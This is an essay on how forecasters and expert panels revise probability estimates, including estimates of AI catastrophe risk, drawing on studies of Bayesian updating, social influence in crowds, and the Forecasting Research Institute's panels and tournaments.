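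For example, before two coin tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The other half of the time, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

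People who underreact to evidence move their estimates less than their growing certainty justifies, and people who overreact move them more. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters who gave evidence 75% of its proper weight had movement equal to 73% of the fall in uncertainty. Movement was 127% of the fall for forecasters who gave evidence 125% of its proper weight.

Real forecasters' estimates mostly move too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could account for. Random noise in the answers also increases measured movement, but the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess. For a true belief of 50%, reported answers would have to span almost 50 percentage points.

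The excess can be far greater in a repeated survey of ordinary people. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to Americans' expectations about their wages and found that movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to produce this. So there is no general reason to assume that people cling to their first answer when they answer the same question again months later, and some may be making up a new one.

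### Why these tests rarely work on AI panels

Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions from each person, which means three rounds. Many elicitation exercises stop at two.

Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb for the movement test is that the squared changes in the data should add up to at least 3. A change from 2% to 4%, which doubles someone's estimate of a catastrophe, contributes 0.0004, so it would take 7,500 revisions of that size. Questions with mid-range probabilities can need far fewer revisions. A change from 40% to 60% contributes 0.04, so 75 of those are enough.

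The series of estimates also have to be independent of each other, which they aren't when everyone answers the same question. If a new AI system surprises 200 people at once, their revisions are closer to one observation of how people react than to 200. Forecasting tournaments address this by asking each person about many unrelated events, but most AI risk panels don't.

Even with plenty of data, the movement test can't show that someone should have revised an estimate and didn't, which is what a panel organiser would most like to know. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who misses or ignores a piece of evidence can still pass, because her estimates look like those of a Bayesian who never received it. A respondent who types 2% in every round passes because her estimates show zero movement and zero change in uncertainty. Nordhaus's test can't detect the problem either, because she has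 made no revisions to correlate.

Small revisions in one direction can falsely suggest underreaction when an event has a deadline. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 1 in 8 and doubles with each week that passes without one. An observer who knew nothing about the gaffes would see the forecast rise week after week and suspect underreaction. Because a rational person can produce such a series, they conclude that a single series of very small movements can never prove anyone irrational.

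The same pattern arises in reverse with forecasts of AI catastrophe. A forecaster who correctly lowers an estimate from 10% to 8.1%, 6.1%, 4.1% and 2.1% as time passes without a catastrophe makes four revisions in the same direction. These declines are balanced by the 10% of cases in which the catastrophe happens and the estimate jumps to 100%, but if the question is about extinction, nobody would survive to run the test in those cases. Researchers would have to work out how much each estimate should have fallen because of the passage of time, and look for patterns in the remaining changes.

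### Small steps and accurate forecasters

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that people who revised their forecasts in small steps were more accurate than those who revised in large steps. If insufficient adjustment were the main problem, one would expect the reverse. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The team's most accurate members were the original superforecasters.

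The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and couldn't see each other's forecasts. They answered questions such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a given date, and could change their answers at any time until the question closed. Atanasov and colleagues measured three habits: how many different forecasts a person made on a question, how large the changes were, and how often the person deliberately entered the same figure again. Someone who says 25%, confirms it, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average change of 28 points.

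The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, a squared-error measure that here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. To avoid mistaking luck for a pattern, they measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and used those habits to predict that person's accuracy on the other half.

| Habit | Low (predicted Brier score) | High (predicted Brier score) |
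|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (0.39) | 2.8 (0.33) |
| Average size of a change | 10 points (0.33) | 31 points (0.39) |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last figure | 1% (0.35) | 37% (0.37) |

Each row compares people one standard deviation below the average on that habit with people one standard deviation above it, with the other habits held at their averages. People who made frequent, small changes did best.

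Making small changes and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started out no better than anyone else but became more accurate as the question went on, and they also clicked on more news links.

Repeating a figure, as a panel member does by entering 1% every time, was associated with slightly worse accuracy, but the relationship is too weak to be much use for identifying bad forecasters. On its own, the share of repeated figures had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). The association appears only after accounting for the other habits, because people who frequently visit a question both change and confirm their forecasts more. It also disappears in a model that adds measures of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

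Atanasov and colleagues then tested whether forecasters should have revised their estimates more. They took each forecaster's series of forecasts, stretched or shrank every change by up to 30%, and rescored the final forecast. Stretching the changes by 20% to 30% improved the average score by only 0.3%, while shrinking them made it up to 4% worse. About 65% of people would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. So forecasters in this tournament tended to adjust too little, but this barely affected their scores. The gap between forecasters who made small changes and those who made large ones was far bigger, with average scores of 0.22 and 0.29 respectively.

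This result has to be reconciled with the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found, also in Good Judgment data. Atanasov and colleagues also found too much volatility on average by that measure, with only the forecasters who revised in small steps at about the right level. The most likely explanation is that people moved their estimates too often or too far, yet still revised too little overall. A forecaster can move up and down for no good reason, which adds movement, and still finish too close to where she started. Advising her simply to move more or less would not be good advice, because she is responding to the wrong things.

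The results of training support the same conclusion. The organisers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of instruction in finding base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained participants made 12% smaller changes, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute about 29% of the gain in accuracy to these smaller changes. Nobody had told the participants to make small changes. They probably needed smaller ones because they had started from a sensible base rate.

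For AI risk, this is a reason not to treat small revisions as a symptom of anchoring, but it doesn't justify trusting them. Half of the tournament's questions lasted less than about three months, forecasters received scores, and a person who made small changes usually had some grounds for confidence in their first figure. A specialist who has given an estimate of 3% since 2022 has had no such feedback. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold in areas where large shifts are common, and AI may well be such an area.

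The study measured changes in percentage points, and the average change was 20 points. By that measure, almost every revision of an extinction probability is small, even one that quadruples the estimate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is the closest thing to a long series of this kind on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts answered with care, taking a median of 44 minutes over each of the first three surveys and writing out their reasoning.

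In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first survey for the first time, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists assigned probabilities to different levels of AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. At level 10, AI would rank with the rise of humans.

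In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level changed as follows.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

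The 74% who stayed within one point may still have changed their answers substantially, because one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Someone who moved up by 0.9 falls in this group, although that is more than four times the average expert's change. The remaining 26% moved by more than one point in nine months on a question about 2040. They moved in both directions, so the small averages understate how much individuals changed their answers. Some may have had good reasons, and others may have answered from scratch and arrived at a different number.

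The news of those nine months may have justified a larger revision, since AI advanced faster on some measures than the panel had expected. In a late-2025 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the jump may be smaller than it looks because, as a reader commented, 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15, and four earlier systems had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

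Panelists who had underestimated AI that badly should probably have revised something, but it is less clear that they should have revised their forecasts on the impact scale. A programming score is strong evidence about programming, but a panelist may think that AI's effect on society by 2040 depends more on regulation or on how quickly companies reorganise. For that panelist, the score is only slightly more likely if AI is headed for level 9 than if it is headed for level 8. Murphy and colleagues reported that experts gave level 9 or above a 32% chance in the first survey, and in 2026 the top two levels received a combined 35%. These averages don't come from exactly the same people, but a Bayesian who made that change would have treated the year's news as only about 1.14 times as likely in a world headed for level 9 or above as in one headed for a lower level. Whether that ratio seems too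 low depends on how surprising one found the benchmark results.

Superforecasters revised their estimates nearly twice as much as experts did, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. They may have taken in the evidence faster. They may also have read the experts' views, since Murphy and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, halfway between the two surveys.

The formal tests can't settle this. With only two surveys, each person made one revision, so there is no earlier revision to compare it with. The published averages don't suit the movement test either, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values is consistent with Bayesian updating if we don't know how uncertain the person was about the quantity. The institute does have that information, because panelists gave a probability for every level, but the 264 panelists were responding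 to the same nine months of news, so their revisions would still not be independent.

The institute doesn't say in its summary of the results whether panelists could see their 2025 answers when they gave their new ones. If they could, and especially if the form came pre-filled, some of the stability in their estimates may be anchoring. If they couldn't, the stability more likely reflects a settled view, because few would remember the exact percentages they had assigned to each level nine months earlier.

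The question also doesn't measure risk, because a panelist should raise her expected level whether she comes to believe that AI will cure most cancers or that it will cause a catastrophe. The institute asked about catastrophe directly in its next survey, the one with the 1% figure for 2030, but reported no earlier round for comparison.

That survey does allow a better check. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. If we ignore the middle scenario, a panelist who gives those two figures and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely should estimate 6% overall. If by next year she is 80% sure that progress is rapid, her estimate should be 8.4%. If she still answers 6%, the organisers can ask whether she has changed her mind about how dangerous rapid progress is. If she hasn't, she has revised her overall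 estimate too little. This check works for one person with one revision, and it doesn't require knowing the outcome or asking an outsider to judge the evidence.

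## How other people's estimates change a forecast

A panel member may move toward the other members' estimates because she thinks they know something she doesn't, which psychologists call informational influence. She may also move because she doesn't want to be the only one who disagrees, which is normative influence. Or the estimates may act as an anchor, in which case it makes no difference that they came from other people.

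### Learning from the group or fitting in

In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reviews two classic experiments on conformity. In 1951 Solomon Asch found that people would give a plainly wrong answer to a factual question once they saw that everybody else disagreed. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment in 1955, letting some participants see each other while others exchanged answers anonymously. People conformed in both conditions, but significantly less when anonymous.

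Delphi panels are anonymous too, which should weaken normative influence, though asking outliers to defend their figures may bring some of it back.

Anchoring is harder to separate from informational influence when the number comes from other people, because it usually carries some information. Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that researchers sometimes call it anchoring when people are reasonably using what they know.

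An organiser could separate the three influences by showing everyone the same figure, say 10%, and varying what each group is told. The organiser would tell the first group that a computer had picked the figure at random. If they believed this, any movement toward it would be anchoring. The second group would be told that the figure was the median of an expert panel, and would answer anonymously. Any movement beyond the first group's would be mostly informational. The third group would see the same median but know that the panel would read their answers with their names attached. Any movement beyond the second group's would be normative. Asking the third group again in private would show whether they believed the answers they had given under their names.

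### How far people move

Researchers measure the size of the response with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (other estimate − first estimate)

An expert who starts at 4%, sees a panel median of 10% and revises to 6% has moved 2 of the 6 percentage points between her first estimate and the median, so she gave the median a weight of 0.33. A weight of 0 means she ignored the median, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight also depends on the scale, and the same revision has a weight of 0.43 in log-odds.

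Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured these weights in an online experiment. In it, 1,040 participants estimated things like the number of candies in a jar, saw the average answer of one or more others, and revised. About 84% of the first revisions landed between the person's own answer and the average, or exactly on one of them. The rest overshot the average or moved away from it. Among the 84%, the mean weight of advice was 0.37, and it fell to 0.26 at the second revision.

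The mean of 0.37 includes the 19% of revisions in which the person didn't move at all. In the rest, people moved almost halfway (0.46) on average.

Whether 0.37 is too low depends on how good the advice was. Someone who sees the average of four people, each as accurate as she is, should give it a weight of 0.8, because she is one of five. With only one other person, the weight should be 0.5. Both situations occurred in the experiment, and participants didn't know which one they were in, but 0.37 is below both figures. Participants knew their own reasons and not other people's, and some may have doubted that strangers on the internet were trying hard. But because they were each other's peers, they couldn't on average be more accurate than their peers, so as a group they gave their own answers too much weight.

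People can also follow advice that is often wrong. Collins describes two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with recommendations from an AI model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the 36 recommendations in the test, which cut the model's accuracy to 58%, little better than chance. In the second, the model was right about 60% of the time. Workers who saw its recommendations did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong, and better on those it got right.

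Collins doesn't think this shows a bias, since the workers had good reason to trust the model. That seems right, but it is still a problem for expert panels. If the organiser presents a median as the considered view of twenty specialists, panel members will probably give it the weight such a view deserves, whether or not the specialists knew the subject.

### Showing the median or the mean

The organiser's choice of which number to show can change the panel's answer even if nobody learns anything. Suppose five panel members estimate 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and each then moves halfway to the number shown (a weight of advice of 0.5).

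| | First estimates | Halfway to the median (5%) | Halfway to the mean (9.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1% | 3% | 5.3% |
| Member B | 2% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Member C | 5% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Member D | 10% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Member E | 30% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Panel mean | 9.6% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Panel median | 5% | 5% | 7.3% |

If the panel sees its median estimate, its mean falls from 9.6% to 7.3%. If it sees its mean instead, its median rises from 5% to 7.3%. In both cases, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 29 points to 14.5, so the panel would appear to an outsider to have resolved half its disagreement. After enough rounds like this, the panel would agree on 5% if shown its median and 9.6% if shown its mean.

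One person can also easily move the mean. If Member E had said 90% instead of 30%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be 21.6%, and everybody else would raise their estimates towards it. For extinction risk, most people often give low figures and a few give very high ones, so an organiser who displays the mean will usually lead most of the panel to raise their estimates.

### When forecasters share their errors

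Averaging many estimates helps because some people guess too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone makes together do not cancel. If *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average's error is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

With unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) this is *σ*²/*n*, so twenty forecasters have one-twentieth of the variance of one. With a correlation of 0.4 it is 8.6/20, or 0.43, of *σ*². Dividing *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well:

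20 / (1 + 19 × 0.4) = 20 / 8.6 ≈ 2.3

Recruiting more people hardly helps. A hundred forecasters with the same correlation provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and a larger group would never provide more than that.

The correlation of 0.4 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for extinction forecasts, but it is unlikely to be zero, since AI specialists read many of the same arguments, answer identically worded questions and lack the same evidence. Much of the correlation may therefore exist before anyone sees feedback, and keeping the first estimates private won't remove that part.

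Feedback can make a crowd's bias harder to notice. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) reports that when a crowd starts out biased, people who see each other's answers bunch more tightly around the wrong value, which then looks like agreement.

### Less disagreement without a better answer

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see only each other's estimates. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich in groups of 12, each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times and earned money for every answer close to the truth.

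Each group answered two questions without seeing anyone else's answers, two after seeing the group's mean from the previous round, and two after seeing everyone's individual answers from all previous rounds. The order varied at random. The students earned nothing for agreeing, so they had little reason to conform except to learn from each other's answers.

The answers were heavily skewed. When participants estimated Switzerland's population density, the correct answer was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre and the median first estimate was 130, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the estimates, which is equivalent to judging the group by its geometric mean (132 on this question).

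They reported three effects of seeing other people's answers:

- The spread of estimates fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly.
- The truth moved toward the edge of the group's range. The researchers counted how many estimates lay on each side of the true value, taking the smaller number, so a group of 12 could score at most 6. Groups that saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't.
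- Students became more confident in their answers.

These effects occurred without any discussion, persuasion or authority. Some influence may have begun before the students saw one another's estimates. First estimates seemed to vary more on the questions where nobody else would see them, mainly the ones about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have avoided extreme answers because they expected to feel uneasy when the others saw them. If AI experts do the same, their private first-round estimates won't be fully independent when they know that others will see them in the second round.

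### The dispute over what the experiment showed

Within months, Farrell (2011) published the first criticism, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. He pointed out that the individual students had become more accurate after seeing each other's answers, even though the group hadn't.

Both claims can be true because of an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem:

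average individual error = error of the group's mean + diversity

Here the errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the estimates' mean. Suppose the five estimates in the table are of something countable, such as the percentage of hospitals that will report an AI-assisted break-in this year, and the true figure turns out to be 8%.

| | Average individual error | Error of the mean | Diversity |
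|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 116.4 | 2.6 | 113.8 |
| After moving halfway to the mean | 31.0 | 2.6 | 28.5 |

The average individual error drops by almost three quarters, while the error of the group's mean doesn't change. The drop would be 85.4 whatever the true figure was, although if it were 1%, Member A would have moved away from a correct estimate. The revision is useful to someone who wants each forecaster to be less wrong, but not to someone who will use only the panel's mean.

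Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted that individuals had improved and said the theorem implied they would. He was concerned that a decision-maker who consults the group afterwards would see confident experts with a moderate range of opinions and conclude that the truth must lie inside that range.

The variance formula shows how large that mistake could be. If twenty forecasters with unrelated errors all move halfway to their mean, the spread of their estimates halves. An outsider who treats the revised estimates as independent will then calculate a margin of error half as large as before. But the mean hasn't moved, so its true margin of error is still twice what the outsider calculates. The forecasters' errors now have a correlation of about 0.13, because every revised estimate contains part of the same mean.

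The other criticism is that the experiment was too small. Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran simulations with Lorenz and colleagues' published data and concluded that groups of 12 gave too little statistical power to detect an improvement in the group's answer. Lorenz and colleagues had seen the group's error decline slightly, especially when students saw the mean. So although the experiment is good evidence that influence reduces disagreement, it is weak evidence that influence doesn't improve the group's answer.

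### Larger groups with different connections

Becker and colleagues used groups of 40 and varied whose answers each person could see. In a decentralised network, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. In a centralised network, 39 people saw only the answer of one randomly chosen person at the centre. They ran 13 networks of each kind and eight control groups, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Everyone answered each question three times and was paid more for more accurate answers.

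The table gives the error of the group's mean in standard deviations of the first estimates. For the centralised networks, it separates questions by whether the central person's first answer would pull the group's mean toward the truth or away from it.

| Group | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, centre pulls toward truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, centre pulls away from truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
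| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich, but this time the group's mean became about a tenth more accurate, improving in 12 of the 13 networks. Average individual error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups, so a second look at the question explains little of the gain. In centralised networks, the group's answer depended on whom the researchers had happened to put in the middle, and accuracy did not reliably improve overall.

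Most of the gain in individual accuracy probably comes from the first look at other people's answers. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) found that when people in groups of six guessed proportions, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 points at the first revision and only to 9.8 at the second.

If everyone in a decentralised network moved by the same fraction, we would expect the group's mean to stay the same. Becker and colleagues think the mean improved because people who were closer to the truth moved less. This held even among people who were equally far from the average they saw (a correlation of 0.25 between error and the size of the revision), and groups where the pattern was stronger improved more. Accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another, so the people who moved less weren't simply better estimators, and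 they seem to have had some sense of when they were right.

### When seeing others' answers helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed data from 2,885 participants in four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. They found that the best network structure depended on the distribution of the first estimates. When the first estimates had no long tail, groups did better if everybody had equal influence, but when a few estimates were extremely high, groups did better if one person had more influence than the others.

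Giving extra weight to a randomly chosen leader can improve on a plain mean because one extreme guess can distort the mean, and the leader is unlikely to be the person who made it. On the Swiss population question, giving one-third of the weight to a typical student who said 130 and two-thirds to the mean of 2,644 yields about 1,806. That is still far too high, but it is closer to the correct answer of 184. A panel organiser can guard better against extreme guesses by using the median, which doesn't require a leader.

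It also matters which direction other people's estimates pull a forecast. In most of Becker and colleagues' counting tasks, the first-round median was too low and the mean was higher, so people who moved toward the mean were moving toward the truth. In Zurich, the geometric mean of the first estimates was also below the truth on all six questions. An AI risk panel with a median of 5% and a mean of 9.6% is skewed the same way, but nobody knows whether its median is too low. People's tendency to underestimate the number of candies in a jar is not evidence that they underestimate the risk of extinction.

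*Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that when people were rewarded for their own accuracy, they converged on the group's mean and the group became less accurate. Copying the average is sensible for someone who wants to be close to the truth, but she then no longer contributes what she knew that the others didn't.

A typical Delphi panel meets one of the conditions for improvement because it is anonymous and counts everyone's answer equally. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore class the method as relatively decentralised, and unstructured discussion as centralised because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence. It is much less clear that the most accurate experts on AI risk would revise their estimates least. Someone estimating the number of candies in a jar can tell whether she has counted carefully or guessed, but an expert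 who puts the probability of extinction at 1% or 50% has never found out how such estimates turn out. Her confidence may reflect temperament, or how often she has defended the number in public.

### A talk about extinction

Panel members can also revise their estimates because they hear an argument, whether or not it includes a number. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, the subject of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

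Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys with answers that the researchers could match.

Of these 89 attendees, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same range. The average midpoint rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more.

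| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The familiarity groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference isn't due to experts having less room to go up. It could arise because people were responding sensibly, since a newcomer hears new arguments while someone who has read the book hears a summary of it, or because newcomers are easier to impress. Only two of the ten self-described experts moved, so the fall in that group could easily be chance.

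Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the overall result. If each of the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, the chance of at least 29 raising them would be about 1 in 17,000. But without a control group, the effect of Soares's arguments can't be separated from the effect of thinking about extinction for an hour, or of answering the question a second time. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing him, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this could have affected the answers even though the survey was anonymous.

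The event also favoured one side. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one, and no second speaker argued that the risk was low. A persuasive sceptic speaking for the same length of time might have lowered the estimates just as much, in which case the survey would be evidence that audiences move toward whoever is speaking. The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to come and already put the risk at about 50%. The median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume unimpeded development.

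Another problem is that attendees gave the familiarity ratings only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might well decide that she hadn't known much before, and that alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that attendees had updated their beliefs. It may be, but the students in Zurich also became more confident after seeing each other's guesses, and their groups' guesses were no closer to the truth.

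A better version of the survey would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk on an unrelated subject, and would ask about familiarity at the start. It would also repeat the probability question a month later, without the speaker present.

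## Two studies in which forecasters barely moved

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and had them argue for weeks or months. They moved far less toward each other's views than strangers did when guessing the number of candies in a jar, who moved more than a third of the way toward other people's answers.

### The 2022 tournament

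The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses those two numbers, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.) Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on extinction risks in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth, teams read what other teams had written. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

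The tournament needed another way to reward forecasts for later dates, because no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments on questions that have no answer yet. The tournament used one such method, reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and the superforecasters, and those who predicted other people's forecasts most accurately scored highest.

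Suppose an expert puts the probability of extinction by AI at 10%, and predicts a median of 4% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. If the medians turn out to be 3% and 0.38%, her score depends on how close her two predictions are to those medians, not on her own 10% estimate. She therefore has a reason to learn how superforecasters think, but no financial reason to agree with them.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give low estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had discussed forecasts with for years. People may also have assumed that others thought as they did, in which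 case anyone whose own estimate was near the group medians would have scored well without special insight. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

### What changed between the first and last forecasts

The final medians for AI were as follows.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
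| Human extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 started at 6%, and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The experts halved theirs to 3%, a fairly large revision toward the superforecasters, but the superforecasters also lowered theirs, moving away from the experts. Over four months, the gap between the medians shrank by about 18% in log-odds, and Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially moved the other.

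Some participants may never have seen the other group's arguments. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, yet the final extinction median covers 29 AI experts. It probably includes the last forecasts of people who left early, and anyone who left before the groups mixed would appear unmoved by arguments they had never seen. Those who stayed had less energy for the exchange. One participant recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters were talking to each other, they had already spent months on the project, and the organisers no longer required anyone to post. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for the discussion and had wanted to set up calls.

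### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar criticism. He suspected that many participants were new to arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute's follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), tried to fix this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

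It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended several of them.

Participants debated on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. Each call paired one sceptic with one concerned participant, who had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read an introductory series on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

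The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

| Group | | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | End | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| | End | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

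The groups' medians moved slightly closer together, and both groups' means fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

If we treat each group's starting median as advice to the other, the sceptics moved about 3% of the way toward the advice and the concerned about 5%, measured in log-odds. The people guessing candies moved 37% of the way, though that was measured in percentage points.

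Even these small movements overstate the effect of the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk following the recent release of GPT-4. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%, a total of 38 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the whole group's decline. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and one gave no reason.

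News could just as easily have hidden an effect of the arguments as created the appearance of one. A concerned participant might have become more worried after finding the sceptics' case weak, and then less worried because regulators were starting to pay attention. Without a comparison group that followed the news but took no part in the debate, we can't say how much the arguments moved forecasts in either direction.

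### Effort and rewards

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why forecasters in the follow-up barely moved. Rosenberg and colleagues paid them for up to ten hours a week, and some worked extra hours unpaid. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. For example, the sceptics had argued that killing every human is very difficult and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned participants named both points when they summarised the sceptics' position.

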